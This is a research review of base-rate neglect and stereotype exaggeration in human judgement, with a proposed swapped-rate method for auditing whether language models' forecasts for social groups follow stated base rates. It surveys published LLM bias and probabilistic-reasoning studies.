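False beliefs can also come from true statistics. If a pool of 80 men and 20 women has four men and one woman among its five best performers, then 5% of each sex reached the top, and the figures give no reason to prefer men. Participants in *Base Rate Neglect as a Source of Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* who saw such figures were less likely to hire women because they looked at women's share of the top performers without adjusting for women's share of the pool.

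*Statistical Discrimination Against Underrepresented Groups* (Hagmann, Sajons and Tinsley, 2022), an earlier version of the work, reports an experiment on gender with 3,002 participants and one on race with 2,000. In the experiment on race, the pool of workers matched the United States population, and the non-White workers did better than the White ones. According to HKUST (2025), a summary from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, few non-White workers appeared among the top performers because they made up only about a fifth of the pool. Participants wrongly concluded that non-White workers did worse.

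The two remaining experiments addressed other explanations. One indicated that participants were making a statistical mistake rather than trying to discriminate against a particular group. In the other, participants could choose which information to see. They disproportionately chose the figures about top performers, which made their beliefs less accurate.

Bordalo and colleagues use the Irish to distinguish exaggerating a real difference from neglecting group size. There are so few Irish people that they make up only a small share of the world's redheads. Someone who mistook that share for the frequency of red hair among the Irish would guess too low, but people guess too high. Unlike exaggeration, this mistake depends on a group's size, and it makes members of a small group seem less likely to have any outcome, good or bad. It could explain why people underrate a minority's ability, but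 it can't explain a stereotype of a small group as criminal, because the same mistake with arrest figures would make the group look unusually law-abiding.

### Known rates, distorted evidence

People can also know the rates and still exaggerate the difference between two individuals. Esponda, Oprea and Yuksel (2023), in *Seeing What Is Representative*, asked participants to estimate a number between 0 and 100 assigned to an imaginary person from an orange or a green group. The average was 60 in the orange group and 40 in the green group. Participants had to pass a quiz on the two distributions, which stayed on the screen throughout. They learned the person's group, then saw a grid containing as many black dots as the person's number for a quarter of a second, too briefly to count them. Each participant made 75 estimates and saw the correct answer every time.

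In the second half of the experiment, estimates were still too high by an average of 1.8 for the orange group and too low by 1.7 for the green group. The bias disappeared among participants who dealt with only one group. Among those who saw the dots before learning the group, it mostly disappeared with practice. If participants had misremembered the groups, the order should have made no difference. Esponda and colleagues conclude that knowing the group changed how people saw the dots, making the evidence look more typical of the group than it was.

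A second error worked in the opposite direction. Because the dots were hard to read, participants should have given the group's average a weight of about 0.44 in their estimates, but they gave it only 0.16 to 0.20, which is a form of base-rate neglect. For an orange person and a green person who both have 50 dots, the correct estimates are about 54 and 46, and the fitted results for the participants are close to that, at 53 and 46. Without the distorted view of the dots, the same participants would have answered about 52 and 48. Half of the gap in their answers therefore came from misreading the evidence, and base-rate neglect happened to hide this error by narrowing the gap.

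Changing the order of information could therefore reduce discrimination. Showing the evidence first halved the gap between people with the same number of dots, without reducing accuracy. Correcting the base-rate neglect as well would make the estimates about 25% more accurate but more than double the remaining gap. Dots and coloured groups are very different from job applicants, and Esponda and colleagues expect the distortion to shrink when the evidence is hard to misread. It should therefore be small with a stated likelihood ratio, but could be much larger with a CV or a page of case notes.

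### What happens when the forecaster knows the true rates

If a false belief comes from ignorance, telling people the true rates should correct it. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2021), in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, propose this as a test, because people who keep a belief after seeing accurate information probably have a motive for holding it. Esponda and colleagues cite two studies in which statistics reduced or eliminated discrimination based on false beliefs. They also cite evidence that racial bias in bail decisions may stem from judges' exaggerated beliefs about the danger of releasing Black defendants, so accurate figures might help there too.

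A group's name can affect how people treat it, even when the statistics are the same. In *Preference-based hiring decisions and incentives*, Gioia and Immordino (2023) gave all employers the same information about the ability of two groups at tasks that men do better on average. Only some employers knew that the groups were men and women. Employers discriminated against the women, the lower-performing group, only when they did not know the groups' genders. This is a label effect, a difference caused by the group's name rather than the statistics, and here it favored women, contrary to the stereotype.

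The kernel-of-truth model can be read in two ways when the group rates are stated. The model describes a distortion in recall, so on a strict reading it predicts no exaggeration while the forecaster can see the rates, here 12% and 8%. Participants in the T-shirt experiment also saw the true numbers, but they had to answer from memory. On a looser reading, the contrast between the two rates is enough to distort them, and the answers become 17.6% and 5.3% if s = 1. The table shows what each account predicts when a forecaster knows only the group rates, and when the forecaster also has a vague description that is equally strong evidence in both groups. The last column reverses the stated rates and assumes the common stereotype is that members of A lose their jobs.

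| Account | Told 12% for A and 8% for B | Same rates plus a vague description | Told 8% for A and 12% for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs are accurate, or wrong only through ignorance | 12% and 8% | Log-odds gap stays at 0.45 | 8% and 12% |
| Kernel of truth, distortion in recall only | 12% and 8% | Log-odds gap stays at 0.45 | 8% and 12% |
| Kernel of truth, distortion of stated rates (s = 1) | 17.6% and 5.3% | Log-odds gap triples | 5.3% and 17.6% |
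| Distorted reading of evidence | 12% and 8% | Log-odds gap widens | 8% and 12% |
| Neglect of group size | 12% and 8%, but errors if told each group's share of cases | Log-odds gap stays at 0.45 | 8% and 12% |
| Prejudice against A | Above 12% for A | Log-odds gap widens | Above 8% for A |

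## How can an audit separate stereotyping from accurate group differences?

Researchers usually test a language model for bias by sending it the same prompt twice, changing only the group label, and counting any change in the answer as bias. That is reasonable when the answer should not depend on the group, but a forecast often should. In the job-loss example, this test would fail a model that correctly gave 12% for group A and 8% for group B, and pass one that gave 10% for both.

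Most published tests count accurate group differences as bias. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 sets of fairness questions for language models and found that 32 treat any difference between groups as unfair. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Prejudice and Volatility*, measured the probabilities that 12 older models gave to male and female words in sentences about occupations. They defined an unbiased model as one that gives each sex 50%, unless the sentence contains a clue to the person's sex. By that standard, a model that gives a nurse an 85% chance of being a woman is biased even if 85% of nurses are women.

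Wang and colleagues separate questions about how the world is from questions about how it should be. Whether two people with identical CVs should both get an interview is a question of the second kind, so it is a fault if a model's answer differs between them. How likely each of them is to lose their job is a question of fact.

Economists who study discrimination by people also can't tell from unequal treatment alone whether the cause is an accurate belief, an inaccurate belief or dislike of the group, as Bohren and colleagues point out. They reviewed empirical papers from 1990 to 2018 and found that fewer than 7% considered inaccurate beliefs. Their test, which gives people the true figures for each group and checks whether the unequal treatment changes, also works for a language model.

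### What a number in the prompt changes

Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2025), in *What's in a Name?*, tested how much including a number in a prompt affects a model's answers. They wrote 42 prompts asking for advice about a named person, and used 40 names that Americans strongly associate with Black or white men or women. They ran every combination 100 times, mainly on a version of GPT-4 from late 2023. The prompts gave no details, a description, or a description and a number. The table shows average answers for Black names, then white names.

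| Question | No details | Description | Description and a number |
|---|---|---|---|
| First offer for a bicycle | $74, $154 | $338, $342 | $394, $394 |
| First offer for a house | $351,640, $348,488 | $275,710, $302,528 | $449,412, $449,675 |
| Chance of winning a chess game | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.83, 0.81 | 0.76, 0.76 |
| Chance of winning a city council seat (%) | 43, 43 | 43, 43 | 45, 52 |

In most scenarios, the gap disappeared when the prompt included the number. The chess answers were also correct. The prompt gave the named player a rating of 1800 and the opponent 1600, and the standard chess rating formula gives the stronger player an expected score of 0.76.

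A description alone was less reliable. It nearly eliminated the gap for the bicycle but created one for the house, and some of GPT-4's answers included the assumption that the white seller lived in a more expensive neighbourhood. In the council race, the gap appeared only when the prompt included the amount of money the candidate had raised. A likely reason is that a chess rating almost determines the answer, but with campaign funds the model still has to assess the candidate.

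Salinas and colleagues accept that some people may consider such gaps justified, for instance if a model gives more cautious investment advice to people who are likely to have less money. Without a benchmark, nobody can say whether $275,710 or $302,528 is the better offer. An audit of forecasts therefore has to start by stating the base rates it will use as a benchmark.

### The swapped-rate design

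An auditor could tell the model that 12% of group A workers and 8% of group B workers at a named company lost their jobs last year. Naming the company matters because the true rates may differ elsewhere. The auditor then asks how likely it is that a group A worker, picked at random from that year's staff list, lost their job. The auditor repeats the question with only the worker's group changed, and compares the two answers with 12% and 8%.

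This shows that the answers depart from the stated rates, but not why. If the answers are too far apart, the model may be exaggerating the stated difference or adding a belief about the groups. To find out which, the auditor swaps the rates, so that the prompt gives 8% for A and 12% for B. A model that only exaggerates will then put B too far above A, while a model with a stereotype about A will still give estimates for A that are too high. The auditor checks this interpretation with three further conditions.

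| Condition | Stated rates | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original | A 12%, B 8% | Whether the answers depart from the stated rates |
| Swapped | A 8%, B 12% | Whether the departure follows the figures or the label |
| Equal rates | A 10%, B 10% | The label alone, with no stated difference to exaggerate |
| Invented groups | 12% and 8% | Exaggeration alone, because no stereotype exists |
| No label | 12%, or 8%, for "workers" | Whether the model can repeat a rate, and which label moves the answer |

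The last condition is needed because a gap between A and B can't show whether the model raised A or lowered B.

A model could pass all five by copying the figure from the prompt. Some prompts should therefore add a fact that requires a calculation, such as that the employer is losing money. In the original condition, this fact raises the correct answers to 29.0% and 20.7%. Other prompts could add a vague description, which lets a stereotype influence the forecast more but leaves the size of the correct answers uncertain.

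The auditor needs to repeat each prompt many times because answers vary between runs. Rounding adds noise, since the step from 7% to 8% changes the log-odds by 0.14, almost a third of the gap the auditor is trying to measure. An answer of 0% has no finite log-odds, so the auditor must decide in advance how to treat it. Repeating one prompt doesn't show whether the result depends on the prompt's wording, which is why Liu and colleagues used many different sentences and separated a model's average lean from its variation between contexts.

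The auditor should also count the times a model declines to answer instead of discarding them, because they may be more common for one group. When the house question included no details, GPT-4 failed to give a number in 31 of 2,000 requests with Black names and 12 of 2,000 with white names.

### A worked example

The answers in this example are invented. With the original rates, a model's answers are 16% for A and 7% for B. After the swap, they are 10% for A and 11% for B.

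| Stated rates | Stated gap in log-odds | Model's answers | Model's gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 12%, B 8% | 0.45 | 16%, 7% | 0.93 |
| A 8%, B 12% | −0.45 | 10%, 11% | −0.11 |

All the gaps are A minus B. We can split the model's gap into a part that follows the label and a part that follows the figures:

model's gap = label effect + amplification factor × stated gap

The stated gap changes sign in the swap and the label effect does not. Averaging the model's two gaps therefore leaves only the label effect, and halving the difference between them leaves only the part that follows the figures:

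label effect = (0.93 + (−0.11)) / 2 = 0.41

amplification factor = (0.93 − (−0.11)) / 2 / 0.45 = about 1.15

A label effect of 0.41 means the model gives a member of A about 1.5 times the odds it gives a member of B when the stated rate is the same. If the prompt gave 10% for both groups, we would expect answers of roughly 12% for A and 8% for B. The label alone would create a difference almost as large as the one in the original figures.

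The amplification factor of 1.15 means the model also exaggerates the stated difference by about 15%. A factor of 1 is correct, a factor of 0 means the stated difference has no effect on the forecasts, and a factor between 0 and 1 is a form of base-rate neglect. In the original condition, the model's gap is 0.48 too large. The label accounts for 0.41 of that excess and exaggeration for 0.07. An auditor who didn't run the swap would see a gap twice the correct size and might attribute the whole excess to exaggeration.

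| Pattern | Answers when A is 12% and B is 8% | Answers when A is 8% and B is 12% | Label effect | Amplification factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 12%, 8% | 8%, 12% | 0 | 1 |
| Pure exaggeration | 14.6%, 6.5% | 6.5%, 14.6% | 0 | 2 |
| Pure stereotyping | 14.6%, 6.5% | 9.8%, 9.8% | 0.45 | 1 |
| Prompt ignored, answers from memory | 12%, 8% | 12%, 8% | 0.45 | 0 |
| Groups treated alike | 10%, 10% | 10%, 10% | 0 | 0 |
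| Worked example | 16%, 7% | 10%, 11% | 0.41 | 1.15 |

Pure exaggeration and pure stereotyping can produce identical answers until the auditor swaps the groups' rates in the prompt. Without that swap, a model that ignores the rates in the prompt and answers from what it learned in training can look perfectly accurate.

A label effect isn't always prejudice, because the model may be answering from memory. If a prompt states that 25-year-olds die more often than 85-year-olds, a sensible reader suspects a misprint. Swapping the group labels works best when the rates would be believable either way round and the model has no other information about the population. Even then, a label effect is a stereotype-consistent departure only if people hold the stereotype, which the auditor has to establish separately, for instance with a survey.

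The formula assumes that the label adds the same amount before and after the swap. Testing this assumption takes a third measurement, from the equal-rate condition, because the two from the swap will always fit two unknowns. If the gap in the equal-rate condition is far from 0.41, the formula is too simple, perhaps because the model follows statistics more closely when they agree with the stereotype.

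The auditor should also compare each forecast with its own benchmark, because a model can get the gap between groups right while getting both forecasts wrong. If a model answered 29% and 21% when the prompt contained only the rates, the gap would be almost right, but both forecasts would be far too high.

### Names or explicit labels

The design labels groups explicitly so that it is clear which group each stated rate applies to. Many audits use names instead, following experiments in which researchers sent employers fictitious CVs. But a name doesn't show for certain which group a person belongs to. If a name suggests group A with a probability of 70%, the right forecast is 0.7 × 12% + 0.3 × 8%, or 10.8%, and an auditor who expects group A's rate of 12% will wrongly think it is too low.

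Models often don't infer a group from a name. For *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues sent 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice to GPT-5.2 and two small open models. They signalled the user's race or sex through an explicit statement, a first name or an earlier conversation, and also signalled race through dialect. When they asked GPT-5.2 to guess the user's race, it identified 99.3% of Black users from an explicit statement but only 9% to 36% from a name, depending on the list of names. In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, at least two cues produced racial gaps in opposite directions. Names also suggest social class, so a gap between names may not be due to race.

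The results of name-based audits also differ between older and newer models. Salinas and colleagues found that names associated with Black women got the worst results overall in GPT-4 and five other models that are now old. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026 on whether to offer phone interviews to pairs of job applicants who differed only in name. GPT-3.5, the oldest model, recommended interviewing applicants with white names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black names. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names, and nine favoured Black names by 0.4 to 3.0 points. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026), a hiring audit of 29 models and 177 occupations, likewise found an advantage for female and Black candidates, but a penalty for disabled ones.

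In these hiring audits, the models had to make a decision without being given any base rates. The results show that a label or name can move a decision in either direction, but not whether the models' beliefs about the groups are accurate.

Explicit labels cause a different problem. Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026), in *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, examined tests that insert a group label into a fixed sentence, such as "A [race] cartoonist is a person who specializes in drawing cartoons or comics." They asked small and mostly older open models, including Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, whether each sentence was positive, neutral or negative. Many of the models misclassified sentences about white people as negative more often than sentences about other groups.

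Kohankhaki and colleagues doubt that this is real hostility to white people. English-language writers seldom mention that someone is white, so "a White cartoonist" is an odd phrase, and that oddness may affect the models. This is still a conjecture, since testing it would probably require training a model on text that labels every group equally often. They suggest also running each sentence with no label and with a neutral placeholder, though a sentence with no label doesn't stand for white people alone. The experiments tested sentiment, and the results may not apply to forecasts. But an auditor who leaves out the no-label condition could mistake the effect of an odd phrase for a belief about a group.

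### One person at a time or a comparison

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) asked 14 models to judge appeals for financial help. The models favoured ethnic minorities when they rated one appeal at a time, but penalised some minority groups when they ranked several side by side. The models also divided $10,000 among people. The racial gap was $36 when the appeals differed only in names, and $121 when the stories differed too, which made the test less obvious.

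The reversal has not appeared in other subjects. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent job applications, loan applications and emergency medical cases to Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Kimi K3, Qwen3.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models rated cases, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked four cases at a time. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for the number of tests. But for rankings of loan applications and medical cases, the data could not rule out a penalty as large as the one Lukk found.

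The models always ranked the four cases equal when they differed only in the names. They also did so when the cases differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties are not evidence about how the models treat race. When asked afterwards what such a request was for, the models usually described it as a test of fairness or bias, even when only the hobby varied. They gave that answer only 2% of the time for mixed cases of differing quality. A bare statement of two group rates is likely to look like a test too, so an auditor should place some of the questions in ordinary case files.

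Vohra and Ravikiran also checked their method in ways that would suit an audit of forecasts. They planted gaps of known size in the rankings, and their analysis measured a gap of 0.50 as 0.48 but could not reliably detect gaps of 0.10 or less. They also found a mistake in one of their side experiments, where Black names seemed to receive much lower ratings because they had happened to appear on weaker applications. The gap disappeared when both groups had the same applications.

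The safest way to audit forecasts is to ask about one person per session. The auditor can still vary whether the prompt mentions the other group's rate. On the looser reading of the kernel-of-truth model, the contrast between the rates causes the exaggeration, so the forecast for a member of A should be 12% when the prompt gives only A's rate of 12%, and higher when it also gives B's rate of 8%.

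### Order and answer format

The order of the groups or options can affect a model's answers as much as the groups do. In the rankings by Vohra and Ravikiran, the first case in the list gained about a tenth of a place, an effect at least comparable to that of any group. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, tested 12 models on questions about stereotypes, including several built to return a choice with probabilities instead of text. Swapping the order of the options changed between 0% and 72.6% of the choices, depending on the model. In one case, the probability of picking the more stereotypical of two sentences was 1.00 when it came first and 0.005 when it came second. The average of the two is almost exactly 0.5, which looks neutral even though the order decided nearly every answer. An auditor should therefore report the results for each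 order as well as the average.

The order of the questions also affects the answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered differently depending on whether it estimated who was the doctor before or after estimating how many nurses perform surgery. Asking each question in a new session avoids this.

A model's token probabilities can also lean towards a stereotype when its chosen answers do not. Mozo Quesada and colleagues found such a lean behind the "unknown" answers that one commercial model gave to 99.5% of the questions with too little information to answer. Token probabilities are not necessarily better forecasts, since Cruz and colleagues found them far too confident in instruction-tuned models. It is best to collect both answers and probabilities where possible and calculate the label effect separately for each.

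### An event or a record of it

Crime benchmarks can misstate group differences in offending because the available figures mostly count arrests. Nobody observes all offending, so developers train and test risk-assessment tools on records such as new arrests or convictions, as *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) explains. For less serious offences, which make up most arrests, the chance that an offence leads to an arrest probably differs between racial groups. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) found that the likelihood of arrest for violent crime also varies with the offender's race, although some researchers have regarded those arrests as a safer measure.

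Suppose that 10% of the people in each of two groups, A and B, commit an offence in a given year, and that police arrest 60% of the offenders in A, 40% of those in B and nobody else. The arrest rates are then 6% in A and 4% in B. These rates are correct as forecasts of arrest, but as forecasts of offending they are too low for both groups and imply a difference that doesn't exist.

The distortion in real data may be large. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) analyzed data from COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool used by US courts, to estimate the gap in recorded reoffending between otherwise similar Black and white people. The estimates ranged from 12.42% to 19.01%, depending on the method. The paper treats this gap as strong but not conclusive evidence of racial bias in arrests. People who look similar in a dataset may still differ in ways it doesn't record.

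An auditor who gives arrest rates in a prompt must therefore ask about arrest. If the question is whether the person will "reoffend", those rates don't determine the answer, and a model whose forecast departs from them may be correctly accounting for unequal policing. Similarly, an auditor who gives diagnosis rates must ask about diagnosis rather than illness, because a recorded diagnosis depends partly on who sees a doctor.

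## Do language models use the base rates they are given?

Three of four large models from 2023 and 2024 used the stated base rate in a well-known textbook problem. It is unknown whether today's models do the same when they forecast illness, job loss or arrest for members of real social groups. A direct test would give the model the outcome's rate in each group, vary the group a person belongs to, and compare the model's forecasts with those rates. No published experiment appears to do all three.

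Several studies have stated base rates or varied a person's social group, but none of those described here did both. *Will the Real Linda Please Stand up...to Large Language Models?* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) and *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) included problems with stated base rates but did not vary anyone's social group. Vitali and Banaji varied a person's sex but let the models supply their own base rates. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) did neither, but it tested a newer model. Salinas and colleagues varied race and sex through names and sometimes stated a number, but the number described the person, like a chess rating, rather than the group.

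| Study | Models | Base rate in the prompt | Social group varied | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2, Llama 2 70B | In some problems | No | A choice or a ranking |
| Bini and colleagues | 12 models from 2022 to 2024 | Yes, for lawyers and engineers | No | A probability |
| Vitali and Banaji | GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No | Yes, sex | A probability, then a choice |
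| Imannezhad and colleagues | GPT-5 | No | No | A probability |
| Salinas and colleagues | Mainly GPT-4 | No, only figures about the person | Yes, race and sex | A number |

### Knowing a rule and failing to apply it

In 2024 Wang and colleagues found that models could break a rule of probability even when they had learned it. Of the 202 problems in their test, ReHeAT, 49 come directly from psychology experiments and 153 are adaptations. One describes Danielle, a sensitive and introspective young woman who wrote poetry in secret at school. The model has to choose whether she most likely studies literature, humanities, physics or natural science. Literature fits her best, but it is one of the humanities, so she can't be more likely to study literature than humanities. In the original experiment, 50% to 56% of people got this wrong.

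GPT-3.5 answered 34.7% of the problems correctly, GPT-4 31.2%, Llama 2 70B 27.2% and PaLM 2 14.8%. Yet the same models got the underlying rules right when the question was purely statistical, such as whether event B is more likely than A and B together. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4's score only to 35.1% and lowered GPT-3.5's to 30.7%. Reminding the models to use their existing knowledge improved their answers. One of the researchers read the models' written reasoning and found that it often relied on a stereotype instead of the details in the problem.

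These scores are a poor measure of how well the models used base rates, because only one of the six types of problem involved them. Most models did worse on two other types, about combinations of events and about categories within categories, such as Danielle's. Wang and colleagues suggest that those types are harder because the statistics are hidden in the meaning of the words, whereas they are mentioned openly in base-rate problems. The scoring was also strict, since a ranking counted as correct only if the whole order was right. All four models date from 2023, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

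### Lawyers and engineers again

Bini and colleagues studied how answers change as models get larger and newer. They asked 12 models 16 questions from psychology, 100 times each, and classified every answer as rational, as the usual human error, or as neither. Ten questions were about beliefs and six were about preferences, such as attitudes to risk.

On the belief questions, newer large models were about 41 percentage points more likely to answer rationally than older models from the same companies, and about 24 points more likely than smaller models of their own generation. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, gave mostly rational answers to all ten questions, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash to five, and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro to two.

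The only question about base-rate neglect was the lawyer-engineer problem, with the original description of Jack. GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B answered it rationally every time, but Claude 3 Opus never did. A tenth of Claude 3 Opus's answers matched the human error and the rest were neither rational nor typically human, although it answered eight of the ten belief questions well. The general trend therefore doesn't guarantee that a particular large model will use a base rate.

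The three perfect scores came on an easier task than the one given to people in the 2025 repeat of the experiment, who moved less than half as far as they should have. Each person saw one version of the problem, with either 30 or 70 engineers, while the models saw both versions in one prompt. The description of Jack was the same in both and only the numbers changed, which makes it obvious that the numbers matter, even with an instruction to treat the two scenarios separately. The problem is also more than fifty years old, and may well have been in the models' training text along with an explanation of the mistake.

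A model can satisfy Bayes' rule here while ignoring whatever Jack's hobbies reveal about his job. The rule requires the odds that he is an engineer to differ by a factor of 5.44 between the two versions. Answers of 90% and 62% meet that requirement, but so do 70% and 30%, which merely repeat the share of engineers in each version.

In another task in the same paper, Bini and colleagues showed six of the models a chart of 40 numbers and asked them to forecast later ones. Each number was a fixed fraction of the one before, plus random noise. The models had to combine the long-run average, which is like a base rate, with the latest number, which is like a fact about an individual. When the fraction is small, the latest number helps little and a good forecast stays close to the average.

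The smaller models, GPT-4o among them, gave the latest number too much weight, as people do. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro weighted it about correctly when they forecast the next number but too heavily when they forecast five steps ahead. Their forecasts of the next number also got worse when the prompt explained the general form of the process, an explanation that had made no difference to people. The explanation did not include the fraction, so the models were not given a rate. Even so, the result suggests that true statistical information does not always improve a model's forecast.

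Telling the models to behave like rational investors raised the share of rational answers to belief questions by only about 3 percentage points across all 12 models.

### Consistent probabilities can still be wrong

Imannezhad and colleagues compared GPT-5 with people on whether each forecaster's probabilities were consistent with one another. Shortly before the 2020 US presidential election, 553 people had each answered 78 questions about how likely Joe Biden or Donald Trump was to win certain states, alone or in combination. In November 2025, the researchers put the same questions to the August 2025 version of GPT-5. They ran one session per person, telling the model to answer as someone of that person's age, sex, education and home state, and as if the result were still unknown.

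The chance that Biden wins both Ohio and Missouri can't be higher than the chance that he wins Missouri. People broke this rule in 58.5% of their answers about such combinations, and GPT-5 in 18.8%. The chance that at least one of two things happens can't be lower than the chance of either one. People broke this rule in 57.5% of their answers, and GPT-5 in 18.7%. When people gave one probability for Trump winning a state and another for Biden winning it, the total differed from 100% by an average of 25 percentage points. GPT-5's totals were almost exactly 100%.

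The design made that last task easy for the model. GPT-5 had access to its seven most recent answers, and the six questions about single states came together at the start, so it could often subtract its answer for one candidate from 100 to get the other's. But people also answered those six questions together and still made large errors.

Good forecasts must be consistent, but a model can be consistent without using a stated rate. A model that exaggerated the gap between job-loss rates of 12% and 8% by forecasting 18% and 6% would still be consistent if it put the chances of keeping the job at 82% and 94%. The variation in age, sex and education doesn't show whether models use the rates either, because it changed who was making the forecast, not whom the forecast was about.

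### Base rates that the models supplied themselves

Vitali and Banaji came closer to the kind of forecast at issue, because a person's sex was relevant evidence in their experiments. Besides the question about a doctor and a nurse, they used one about a pilot and a flight attendant. They told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet that a man and a woman worked for the same airline, one as a pilot and the other as a flight attendant, and asked for the chance that the man was the pilot. This estimate is called a prior, because it comes before the evidence. They then told the models that the man (or, in half of the sessions, the woman) had recently communicated with air traffic control during a flight, and asked for the chance again. They also asked the models to estimate what percentage of pilots and what percentage of flight attendants do this.

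Each model went through 840 sessions. The human answers came from the 348 people whom Cao and colleagues had asked about pilots. The table gives the average answers and the averages calculated by applying Bayes' rule to each respondent's own estimates.

| | People | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior that the man is the pilot | 77–78% | 87% | 93% |
| Man is the pilot, after he contacted air traffic control | 89.7% | 97.8% | 99.5% |
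| The same, implied by own estimates | 94.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Woman is the pilot, after she contacted air traffic control | 67.8% | 92.1% | 95.5% |
| The same, implied by own estimates | 63.1% | 100% | 98.2% |
| Gap between man and woman, in points | 21.9 | 5.7 | 4.0 |
| Gap implied by own estimates, in points | 30.9 | 0 | 1.8 |

The priors in the first row are the models' own beliefs. They don't show whether a model would use a base rate given in the prompt, because the prompts contained none. A model that puts a 93% probability on the man being the pilot might still answer correctly when told that most pilots at this airline are women, or it might ignore that information.

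It is also tempting to conclude that the models exaggerated a real difference, since their priors were higher than people's. That doesn't follow. The correct prior depends on the make-up of both jobs, because the man is the pilot only if the woman is the flight attendant. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 95% of pilots are men and 80% of flight attendants are women. If we pick one pilot and one flight attendant at random and learn that they are a man and a woman, the odds that the man is the pilot are:

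(0.95 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.20) = 76

Odds of 76 to 1 are a probability of almost 99%, so with those figures Claude's 93% would be too low and people's 77% much too low. The priors for doctors and nurses may also be too low. They averaged 72% for GPT-4o, 64% for Claude and 70% for people, but the correct answer would be 93% if 60% of doctors were men and 90% of nurses were women. A researcher would need the real figures for both jobs before calling any of these priors exaggerated.

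### How well the models updated

Both models moved their estimates strongly in the right direction and ended close to the answers their own figures implied. Vitali and Banaji conclude that the models handle this kind of reasoning about as well as people, though more rigidly.

In 99% of GPT-4o's sessions and 96% of Claude's, the estimates implied that flight attendants never communicate with air traffic control. Bayes' rule then gives 100% whatever the prior was, so it is hard to tell from the final answers whether a model weights its prior correctly. Only about a quarter of people ruled out flight attendants completely, so most had to weigh the prior against the evidence.

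The experiment is better at detecting base-rate intrusion, the error of using a group's rate even after the facts have made it irrelevant. GPT-4o's own estimates implied that a person who had contacted air traffic control was certain to be the pilot. Yet its answers implied an 8% chance that the woman was the flight attendant and a 2% chance that the man was. Claude's answers for the man and the woman differed by 4.0 points, while its own estimates justified a difference of 1.8. These errors are small, but both follow the stereotype that pilots are men. People made the opposite error, using sex less than their own estimates implied they should.

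The order of the questions may explain part of this. In half of the sessions, the models estimated who was the pilot before being asked how many flight attendants contact air traffic control. They may not have treated that fact as decisive until they had to put a figure on it.

GPT-4o showed no consistent gap between men and women when judging whether a person who had performed surgery was the doctor or the nurse. When it estimated the percentages of doctors and nurses who perform surgery before making this judgment, it gave a man a 95% chance of being the doctor and a woman 93%. When it estimated them afterwards, it gave a man 96% and a woman 98%.

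### The priors depended on the order of the questions

The order of the questions also changed the priors. GPT-4o's median estimate of the probability that the man was the pilot was 80% when that question came first and 95% when it came after the question about air traffic control. The median for people was 80% in both orders, so GPT-4o's typical answer matched theirs when the question came first. Its average of 87% combines these two very different results. Claude's median was above the human figure in both orders, at 95% when the question came first and 93% when it came later.

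Claude's median prior varied more than GPT-4o's in the doctor task. It was 50%, which treated the man and the woman alike, when Claude was asked for it first, and 71% when the request came after questions about surgery. GPT-4o's median stayed between 70% and 73%. When asked to estimate the percentages at the start of the session, GPT-4o at first refused, but it complied after Vitali and Banaji asked for its best guess.

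A prior that can shift by 15 or 21 points with the order of the questions is a poor substitute for a stated base rate. A researcher would conclude that Claude had no belief about the sex of doctors if they used its first answer as the benchmark, but a fairly strong one if they used its later answer. Stating the rate in the prompt would remove this ambiguity by giving every forecast the same starting point.

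### A number and a choice

In the second part of the pilot task, which came after some unrelated trivia in the same session, each model was told that a man and a woman had both performed surgery. It chose whether the man was more likely, less likely or equally likely to be a doctor. It was then told that a "person X" had said the man was more likely, and it rated how fair, just, accurate and intelligent that statement was.

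GPT-4o and Claude chose "equally likely" in all 840 sessions, compared with 79% of people. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated person X 3.3 on average, GPT-4o 2.2 and Claude 1.0. Claude gave the lowest mark for all four qualities in 96% of its sessions. In those sessions, it had just rated a man who contacted air traffic control about 4 points more likely to be the pilot than a woman who did the same.

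In separate experiments, Vitali and Banaji varied the job and asked the models to share an imaginary 30 cents. People had been much more tolerant of person X when the job was butcher, firefighter or construction worker, but the models rated person X harshly for those jobs too. In every session, Claude gave person X nothing and gave 15 cents to someone who had called the man and the woman equally likely. GPT-4o gave person X about 14 cents and the other person about 15, despite its low ratings of person X.

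Vitali and Banaji found this pattern to be stronger in the models than in people. They call it Bayesian hypocrisy, because the models condemned a kind of reasoning that they had just used. They acknowledge that the model may instead have inferred that person X is prejudiced, or may simply have learned that such remarks about women are taboo. But they argue that the two answers still contradict each other when both are given in the same session.

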